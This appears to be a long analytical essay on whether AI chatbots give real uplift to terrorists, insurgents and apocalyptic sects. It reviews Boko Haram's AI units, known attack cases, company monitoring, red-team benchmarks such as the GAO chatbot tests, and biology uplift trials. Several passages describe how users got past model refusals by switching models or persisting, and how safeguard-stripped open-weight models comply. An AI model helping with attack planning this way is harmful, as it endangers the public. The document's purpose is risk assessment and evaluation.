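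None of the charges involves AI, and no public information about the group shows that its members wanted AI to harm humanity. The little evidence available suggests the opposite. Head Topics summarises a hostile book by a conservative activist who calls the group a "trans death cult". Even this book describes people who feared an AI doomsday, hoped that AI would make them immortal and believed that conscious minds could one day be uploaded into computer simulations. Someone who expects AI to make them live for ever has an unusually strong reason to want it to go well.

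The Zizians' education did not lead them to exotic weapons. The Justice Department says investigators found a .50-calibre rifle, a pistol and hundreds of rounds of ammunition among the group's belongings. The Zajkos and Maland were shot with ordinary guns, and Lind was stabbed. Maland was an agent who had stopped the car, and the other victims had some dealing or quarrel with a member. If the charges are true, the Zizians are an exception to Amodei's rule that ability and murderous intent seldom go together, but they did not use their knowledge of computers to kill anyone.

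A group like this could still become dangerous without wanting a catastrophe. People who are convinced that AI will decide the future, and that nearly everyone else has the wrong values, might try to make sure that the decisive system has theirs, which could be catastrophic for the rest of humanity. No evidence has emerged that the Zizians tried to build such a system. LaSota's trial is about guns and is unlikely to reveal much about her views on AI, though Youngblut's might reveal more if the prosecutors make the group's beliefs part of the motive.

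## How attackers and armed groups have used AI so far

Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, was one of a growing number of attackers who have asked a chatbot for help. Few of the others seem to have wanted anything like the end of humanity, but their cases show what violent people ask for when they think nobody is watching, and how soon they use a new tool in an attack.

### Lone attackers and small cells

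In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. The paper covers twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which somebody used an AI chatbot for operational purposes, such as preparing the attack. It excludes propaganda, the most visible use that extremists make of AI. Fifteen people were behind the twelve plots. Six of the plots ended in completed attacks, which killed twelve people in total. ICCT has learned of at least eleven plots since the beginning of 2025.

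The twelve plots involved fifteen people, so at least nine of the plots were the work of one person. This fits the idea that attackers use chatbots in place of colleagues they lack, but the evidence is weak because many recent attackers in the West have acted alone without AI.

The number of terrorist attacks in the European Union is also small. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 45 in ten member states in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026). About half failed or were foiled, and the attacks killed six people. Police in the EU arrested 486 terrorism suspects that year, about a third of them under 18.

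The attackers and suspects in the best-known AI cases had little in common. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had written that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and gave no political motive. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, allegedly after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. ICCT reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs, allegedly with the help of AI. Among the people in these cases, only Bartkus is publicly known to have held an omnicidal or apocalyptic belief.

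Their requests were modest too. Bartkus asked about explosives, and the Finnish boy allegedly obtained a map of a school campus. These requests fit people who have already chosen an ordinary kind of attack. In an earlier case, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill the Queen, before British police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. The chatbot gave him company but no expertise, and company may matter more than advice to an isolated person.

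Other counts are larger because they use looser rules. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, lists more than 30 publicly known cases worldwide and links them to over 70 deaths, according to the Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz, November 2026). The toll includes everyone killed in an attack for which somebody used AI in some way, so it does not measure how many victims would have lived if the attacker had only had a search engine.

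*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before an explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of evidence to the British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, adds that the cell's engineer also used YouTube. With all three available, nobody can say whether the cell needed the engineer's training, the videos or ChatGPT.

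*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) described a steep rise by December 2025. Some rise was inevitable, because hundreds of millions of people, including violent ones, had taken up chatbots and detectives had learned to look for chat records on suspects' phones. The increase is evidence that attackers consult AI, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is leading people to become attackers.

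### Boko Haram's AI units

An organised group can do more with a new tool than a lone attacker can, because it can train people and divide the work. The best evidence comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who had studied the jihadist movement Boko Haram for almost a decade, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*. The paper draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last active in 2024.

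Juelich's informants described jihadists using AI in a far more organised way than outsiders had assumed. Outsiders had thought that jihadists were slow to take up AI and used it mainly for propaganda. ISWAP's parent organisation, the Islamic State, began running courses in about 2023, both in person and online. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that it also supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on how to word requests. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, the instructors came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere. One former member recalled trainers gathering the top people in a room and demonstrating the software with a projector.

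The factions then set up AI units of five to twenty people. Fighters took their problems to the unit, which asked a model and passed on the answer. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the systems they used. When one model refused, the unit could try another, and a commander told Juelich that the restrictions were manageable.

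This arrangement also got around the region's limited internet access, which might otherwise have kept insurgents from using AI. In neighbouring Chad, only about 13 per cent of people used the internet in 2025. But if a unit of ten has a connection, it can pass AI's answers to several hundred fighters who have none.

The fighters asked AI practical questions about how to use and maintain captured weapons, make bombs more powerful, plan raids and avoid detection, and about why a raid had failed. When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases to stop attacks by motorcycle, ISWAP used AI to work out how riders could jump them, an idea that came from a film. Another former member said that ISWAP used to send 200 men on a raid and might lose 60, until it learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

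OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to Juelich's informants, the guerrillas first used it within months, while fighting several armies in one of the poorest parts of the world. A richer and better-educated group, such as Aum in its prime, would probably not have needed longer. It might not have needed instructors either, since it had plenty of graduates.

Boko Haram had advantages that a sect would lack. It belonged to an international network that had already worked out how to use AI tools. It also faced new practical problems every week and soon found out whether the answers worked. One commander explained the appeal of the tools by saying, "Trial and error can kill you." A small sect preparing a single enormous attack would get far less feedback on whether its methods worked, as Aum's biologists did.

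A group's outlook also affects how quickly it adopts AI. An analyst of jihadist writings finds, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI*, that the Islamic State moves fast because it wants visible results now, while al-Qaeda adopts AI more deliberately because it plans for a war lasting generations. A movement that expects the world to end next year has even more reason to hurry. Asahara, who kept bringing forward the date of his final war, would probably have adopted AI early.

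### Why Boko Haram is not omnicidal

The conflict with Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people and driven some 3.1 million from their homes, but the movement wants to rule people and would have no use for an emptied country. Its leader Abubakar Shekau proclaimed an Islamic state in captured territory in north-eastern Nigeria in 2014. ISWAP has since governed parts of the Lake Chad region, where it taxes farmers, herders and fishermen.

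The 2016 split between Shekau's faction and ISWAP is also evidence that the movement had not decided everyone should die. One of the main quarrels was over Shekau's readiness to kill ordinary Muslims, which his opponents thought wrong and bad for the cause. His faction came closer than ISWAP to treating everyone outside its ranks as a legitimate target, but even he wanted to establish a state.

Juelich told The Decoder that Boko Haram had shown an interest in mass-casualty weapons in the past, but that its use of AI "remains conventional". The models or the group's circumstances may have made such weapons too difficult, or its leaders may not have wanted them enough to try, since guns, drones and home-made bombs were serving them well. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. If the leaders didn't want such weapons enough, we can learn almost nothing from Boko Haram's conventional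 use of AI about a movement that wants a catastrophe for its own sake.

### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich's informants were remembering events from a year or more earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, but Juelich herself, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. By her dates, people who left the movement in 2024 had been out for several months to two years when they were interviewed.

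Juelich's interviewees may have had reasons to distort their accounts. A former bomb-maker might prefer to say that a machine taught him, and a man who wanted to please a visitor interested in AI might have given it too much credit. Some of the praise is clearly exaggerated, such as one man's remark that "we believe it knows everything". Juelich also sought out people who knew about the technology, which makes sense when studying it, but their accounts are weak evidence of how much ordinary fighters relied on it.

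*Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* (Mohammed, 2026) describes the limits of Juelich's study. She had no records from the AI companies and could not corroborate the individual claims, so she could not show that AI had measurably improved the group's capabilities. The evidence that the units exist is stronger than the evidence of their effects, because members of two factions that have fought each other described much the same arrangement, and it is hard to see why they would all invent it.

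There is no comparison with the progress Boko Haram would have made without AI. The group also had the internet and experienced fighters, both its own and foreign. The Islamic State trainers who brought the laptops could also have taught tactics and drone-building themselves. A commander who has lost 60 of 200 men might decide to send fewer next time without any advice. Both factions set up AI units, so neither can serve as a control for the other. A researcher who knew when each local group first got access, and had a reliable record of its attacks, could start by checking whether its losses fell or its attacks became deadlier around that time. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the trainers from that of the software.

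Most of the use Juelich describes dates from 2024. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved a great deal since then, and some probably have. But the models have improved too, so any answers a unit got past the safeguards today would be better than those it got then. In 2026 tests, many chatbots still helped with requests based on real terrorism cases.

### Familiar work, done faster

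Several specialists see little that is new in the same evidence. They argue that terrorists have usually wanted technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs with the Memopark, a small Swiss clockwork timer made to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out. This was inventive, but it did not involve advanced science. Al-Qaeda was more ambitious, and spent years and a good deal of money on chemical and biological weapons before and after 2001, but it never fielded a serious one.

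By these standards a chatbot is attractive to terrorists but a novel pathogen is not. The sceptics therefore expect terrorists to use AI widely but conventionally, for research, translation, propaganda and planning, and so far they have been right. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, accept that new technologies have often made terrorists stronger, as social media did by helping extremists recruit. But they object to the assumption that a technology must transform terrorism because it makes new tactics possible. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight.

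Even people who worry about Juelich's findings tend to agree that AI is more likely to improve what armed groups already do than to lead to new kinds of attack. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, made this argument to Modern Ghana, calling AI a "force multiplier".

The sceptics also doubt that religious militants will trust AI. Jihadists prize scripture and recognised scholars, so a group that took its guidance from software might lose standing with its supporters. That may be true of sermons, but Juelich's informants do not seem to have been embarrassed about using AI for help with bombs and motorcycles. A sect built around a living prophet might be more reluctant, since advice that contradicted the prophet could undermine the prophet's authority.

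Models also make mistakes. An experienced bomb-maker will often recognise a bad answer, but someone who believes the model knows everything may act on it.

Juelich replies that small gains add up. The units used AI for many things at once, and she thinks improvements in recruitment, intelligence, buying parts and secure communication together enabled operations that no single improvement could have, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites. The reasoning is sound in principle and matches Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps. But because the comparison is missing, nobody can say how much of Boko Haram's progress with drones came this way.

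She also points to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, who used Anthropic's Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. This case is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because the AI did a skilled engineer's job rather than just advising someone doing it. But it still helped with a familiar weapon, for a movement that had been firing rockets and missiles for years.

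Much of this dispute is about whether AI is changing terrorism, which is a separate question from whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. The sceptics' main evidence is that terrorists tend to choose practical technology. Aum was an exception, with its plans for lasers and earthquake machines. The generalisation is weakest for the groups most likely to want the end of the world, and none of the AI cases described so far involves such a group.

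A second reason for caution in applying the Nigerian evidence to weapons of mass destruction is that Boko Haram asked about things its members handled every day. They had the motorcycles, trenches and captured guns in front of them, and could tell within hours whether an answer was any good. Their success shows that a model can usefully advise experienced people, but not that it could guide beginners through months of unfamiliar laboratory work.

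### What the AI companies can see

The companies that run the models have evidence nobody else has, because they can read suspicious conversations as they happen. The worrying biology users that Anthropic described in its September 2026 threat report were researchers, not members of a sect or a terrorist group.

This is what one would expect from Amodei's argument, since people who know enough biology to be dangerous mostly have ordinary scientific reasons for asking. It may also reflect how companies search, because a system that looks for advanced questions will mostly find people with advanced knowledge and may miss a novice with terrible intentions whose questions look like homework. Being a researcher also doesn't rule someone out as a danger, as the case of Bruce Ivins showed.

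According to HeadTopics' report on OpenAI's evidence to the Southport inquiry, the company made more than 200 referrals to the police in one quarter over credible and imminent plans for attacks. Brian Fishman, who runs OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, said the number of cases put to him was not surprising given how many people use ChatGPT. The figure does not show how many referrals involved serious plots rather than angry boasts, or how many led to convictions, but it suggests that the public cases are a small part of what AI companies see.

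The inquiry also discussed a case that OpenAI did not report to the police. In June 2025 the company suspended the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had repeatedly asked about gun violence. In early 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. Fishman said OpenAI had not found credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral.

Such a threshold makes sense for school shootings, where most people who write alarming things never act, but it would work badly against a movement like Aum. For most of five years, Aum had no imminent attack that an outsider could have identified, only a long series of questions about bacteria, equipment and chemistry. A company would have to notice the pattern over months and judge that it was sinister.

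Boko Haram's units moved between at least six companies' systems, so each company saw only some of their questions. None of the companies would see a group using an open-weight model on its own computers. The companies also choose what to publish, and they have an interest in showing that their monitoring works and little reason to draw attention to what it missed.

### What the public record can show

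No apocalyptic or omnicidal movement is publicly known to have used AI in a weapons programme. Juelich wrote in December 2026 that known terrorist uses of AI had not yet reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that heads of AI companies and of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, have warned about.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of such a programme. Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, somebody thinks there is a probability $p$ that one exists, and that an existing programme would have become public by now with probability $d$. If nothing has come to light, the probability falls to

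$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, the probability $p$ that such a programme exists is 10 per cent. If a programme would have had a 90 per cent chance of being discovered, the lack of reports lowers that probability to about 1 per cent. If the chance of discovery was 50 per cent, the probability falls only to about 5 per cent, and if it was 20 per cent, to about 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the lack of reports is strong evidence against such programmes only if they are hard to hide.

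Past cases suggest that such efforts are not very hard to hide in their early stages. Nobody noticed Aum's spraying in 1990. Boko Haram was one of the most closely watched armed groups in the world, yet it had been using AI for about three years before anyone published a detailed account of its units. Analysts had relied mainly on propaganda that jihadists posted online, which showed what the groups wanted people to see. Juelich learned about the rest by talking to former members.

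The known cases are a skewed sample. Most became public because the attacker struck, or because the police arrested someone and searched his phone. The sample leaves out careful people who are still preparing, which makes the danger look smaller than it is. It also leaves out people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help or gave them bad advice, which makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is.

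However, a serious programme also requires physical work, which is harder to conceal than a conversation. Someone has to buy equipment, find premises and keep several people quiet, which R.I.S.E. could not manage.

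## Tests of whether AI makes up for missing skill

Researchers give AI models to volunteers and measure how far the volunteers get, because nobody can observe a secret group trying to cause mass destruction. Researchers have used three kinds of test, and each can show something different.

In a willingness test, researchers send a model dangerous requests and count how often it complies. This measures how well the safeguards hold, but not whether an attacker would succeed with the answers, because the testers seldom act on them. In a planning exercise, specialists score attack plans that people have written with and without a model. The difference in scores measures the model's uplift in planning, but a high-scoring plan can still fail when someone tries to carry it out. In a randomised trial of laboratory work, researchers measure uplift on harmless practical tasks. Because chance decides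 which participants get a model, a clear difference between the groups very probably comes from the model. These trials take months, and newer models are usually released before the results are published.

### Whether models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports the results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests whether models comply with requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. In July 2026 the organisation announced that it had sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 leading models, one question at a time. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of responses, and in another 15 per cent they began by refusing but then supplied the content. The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

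That third is probably too low for a persistent user, who would ask again after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism calls the result a conservative floor, since it tested only in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it lists. But the benchmark is weak evidence of how much models would help with a plague, because it covered terrorism in general and developers put some of their strictest filters on biology. The comparison with a web search also rests on judgement, because no group of people tried the same tasks with a search engine.

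The results for altered open-weight models matter more for a sect that wants privacy. Two such models, with their safeguards removed, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. A group running its own copy of a model like that would face few refusals and would be limited mainly by the quality of the model's advice. If open-weight models trail the frontier by a year at most, as Epoch AI estimated, a sect can now run one about as capable as the best models of late 2025.

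The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested what a persistent user can get from ordinary commercial AI services. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. They randomly assigned two of the services to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. Each service refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. In its report, released on 18 November, the GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable".

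The investigators' plans drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and that one proposed attack date did not match the event it was meant to coincide with. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary searching. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the services.

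The test therefore shows that professionals can get past the safeguards of four leading services in a day or two, but not how much they gained by doing so. OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. That would be too late to stop an attacker who needed only a few days of advice, though it might still stop a group like Aum, which worked on its weapons for years.

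### Attack plans with and without a model

RAND, an American think tank, published the best-known early planning exercise in January 2024. Thirty-six people with very different levels of training, working in teams, posed as terrorists and planned a large biological attack. Some had one of two language models, and the rest had only the internet. Teams with one model scored slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly worse, but chance could explain both differences. Plans written with the models' help still had major flaws. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to answer, so the exercise partly measured the safeguards.

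OpenAI ran a larger exercise in the same month with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the difference suggested that people who already know some biology get more out of a model than people who know none, and later trials have made this more plausible.

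RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reached a much more worrying conclusion than the think tank's first exercise. Its researchers held long conversations with three models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But the evidence consists of conversations held by people who could tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice often can't do.

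AI developers have since run their own planning exercises. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, found only one that could show such a trial in mid-2025. That developer, Anthropic, gave two groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

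Anthropic was among the companies that strengthened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025. It did so when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model helped novices, which is weaker than finding that it did. Later trials used better-qualified people. In 2025 Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts with a model averaged 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no protocol was fully workable.

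Anthropic now uses two thresholds for the risk that its models help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon of this kind. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new kind. The company treats several of its models as past the lower threshold and none as past the higher one. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic said the model gives limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it admitted some uncertainty. Its assessments of Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, found that it "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The company therefore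 passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a harder test, in a passage quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The 32 participants worked on one of two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare earths, and 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card attributes this to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies of only superficial relevance and exaggerating the novelty of minor variations.

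The time saved would matter a lot to a company but not very much to Aum, which had five years. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 matters more, because a plan that doesn't work is useless even if it comes quickly. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that the company has not said what score would put a model over that threshold. He also doubts that such tests will give advance warning of the first model to cross it.

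### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025 the best models were beating virologists on written questions about failed experiments. But METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that nobody yet knew whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. In one, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Those with an OpenAI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but with so few participants the difference could easily have been luck.

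*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, which Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The organisers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the techniques, four-fifths of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

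The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive and dividing, assembled loops of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of materials to choose from that included useless ones. Participants could not ask other people for help.

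The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were the cells, the DNA and the virus. Almost nobody did.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
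| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasts came from a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, and both groups to find the tasks much easier than they did.

Four people succeeded with the models and five without them, a result consistent with AI either helping or hindering novices. Hong and colleagues estimate that the success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People who cite it as proof that AI does not help novices are mistaking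 the lack of a statistically significant difference for evidence of no difference.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. People with AI models also reached more of the intermediate stages, by 21 of the 22 measures, and succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. Amodei has claimed that models might double or triple the chance of success. The estimated range includes a doubling, but a tripling looks unlikely for novices with the models of that summer.

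Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them grew more convinced that they were missing something. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Apparently, watching someone handle living cells helped learners more than reading about it. Volunteers who used the models more did no better at the cell task than those who used them less.

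### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that much of the information the Active Site volunteers had was wrong. Their team from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people instead read the volunteers' failure as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because they think the volunteers had all the information they needed.

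A reanalysis focused on the DNA task, the only one of the five that the group with models completed less often than the other group. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of seventeen and a suitable method for joining them. This step is done on a computer, so a good model should have been able to do it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

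About 41 per cent of the people with a sound plan therefore succeeded in the practical work. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and done equally well, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. But even a smaller improvement would change how the trial should be interpreted, because one wrong answer early on had made all the later work pointless for those who gave it.

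Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions, so a trial with current models could find considerably more uplift. How much more is uncertain, since 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed anyway, and correct advice about DNA does not give people manual skill. The researchers' analysis covers what went wrong in the group with models, so it gives more reason to doubt the old result than to expect any particular new one.

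### Why test scores run ahead of results

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

The novices' score came from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio that used eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. They beat the experts on three of the four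 sets that had expert scores, but did worse than the models did alone. Some of that shortfall on the virology test may reflect older models, but some must come from people who ignored a right answer or accepted a wrong one.

A novice with an AI model can outscore a virologist on a written test, yet in the same year novices with models failed at laboratory work. The two tests measure different skills. Experts write the exam questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not recognise bad answers or know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the leaders of the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

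Professional scientists have a milder form of the same problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. They already know basic technique, but experiments take time to run and good ones are hard to choose.

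AI models are also weak at choosing what to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the real records of drug and genetics laboratories. In each task, an AI agent receives everything a laboratory knew at a turning point and must decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they already had the knowledge. The criteria follow one laboratory's decisions, and another good laboratory might have chosen differently, so the scores probably understate the agents' judgement a little. A muddled group could not supply the hints that a capable scientist could give without noticing.

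People who study these weapons disagree about how much protection the remaining gap gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for SecureBio with colleagues who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that relying on an attacker's inexperience is dangerous. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, replies in effect that basic skills are a small part of the job. She lists the physical steps, from getting materials to spreading the result, and thinks AI helps substantially only with the first. As in Sandberg and Nelson's chain, the chance of completing every step stays tiny even if a few become easier.

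The Active Site trial partly supports both views. Specialists had expected the cell task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. That supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But about 94 per cent failed to complete three tasks in a row, even in a good laboratory with the materials provided, which supports Olvera on sequences. The disagreement depends on how many hard steps the easiest catastrophic attack contains, which none of these trials can show because they stop well short of a weapon. Olvera notes that the trial used a virus simpler than influenza and did not cover deployment.

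The volunteers also had both disadvantages and advantages compared with a determined group. They worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study the subject at home or consult anyone, while a sect could work for years, divide the tasks and recruit a biologist. But the volunteers had a legal laboratory, ready supplies and no reason to hide. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

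Volunteers also had reliable feedback. Staff measured their samples, and anyone who submitted DNA for sequencing got the result within 24 hours. The volunteers could find out that they had failed and try again, which Aum's biologists could not do.

### What an AI adviser would do for a badly run sect

Participants in the trials did not answer to a guru. They could drop a method they had decided was hopeless, and nobody's standing depended on defending it. Endo's standing in Aum depended on his programme, so if he had learned from a model that his bacteria were harmless, he would have had a strong reason to hide this from Asahara.

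A model could also make bad judgement worse. The Mythos 5.2 card describes a system that overrates small novelties, a mistake Asahara's scientists made without AI. A leader who wants to hear that an earthquake machine is feasible can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives an encouraging answer. Experts in Anthropic's tests could discount the model's enthusiasm, but Aum's leaders probably would not have wanted to.

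The SecureBio and RAND comparison of 2025 and 2026 models shows that better models require less skill from the user. This would help a sect whose members know little and ask vague questions, and it is the strongest reason to expect that future cults will waste less effort than Aum did. Better models would help much less with secrecy, because a model can suggest precautions but cannot make a disillusioned member keep quiet. The trials did not test secrecy, since their participants had nothing to hide.

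The evidence on discipline is more mixed. In the Active Site trial, 25 of 153 people (16 per cent) dropped out or missed too many sessions, although they were paid by the hour and could earn a bonus. Aum probably kept its workers better, since members carried on after poisoning themselves. But though obedient and persistent, they were not careful, and a model can give someone a checklist far more easily than it can make them follow it.

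The novice trials may also be testing the wrong people. Aum's weapons makers were mostly graduates working outside their own specialities. They were closer to the scientists in the planning exercises, whose written plans improved a good deal with AI, than to undergraduates with no experience of cell culture. Public trials of laboratory work have concentrated on novices, so there is little evidence about how much a model helps a partly qualified scientist in the lab. Tsuchiya, Aum's most skilled chemist, might have gained more from a model than the rest of the sect combined.

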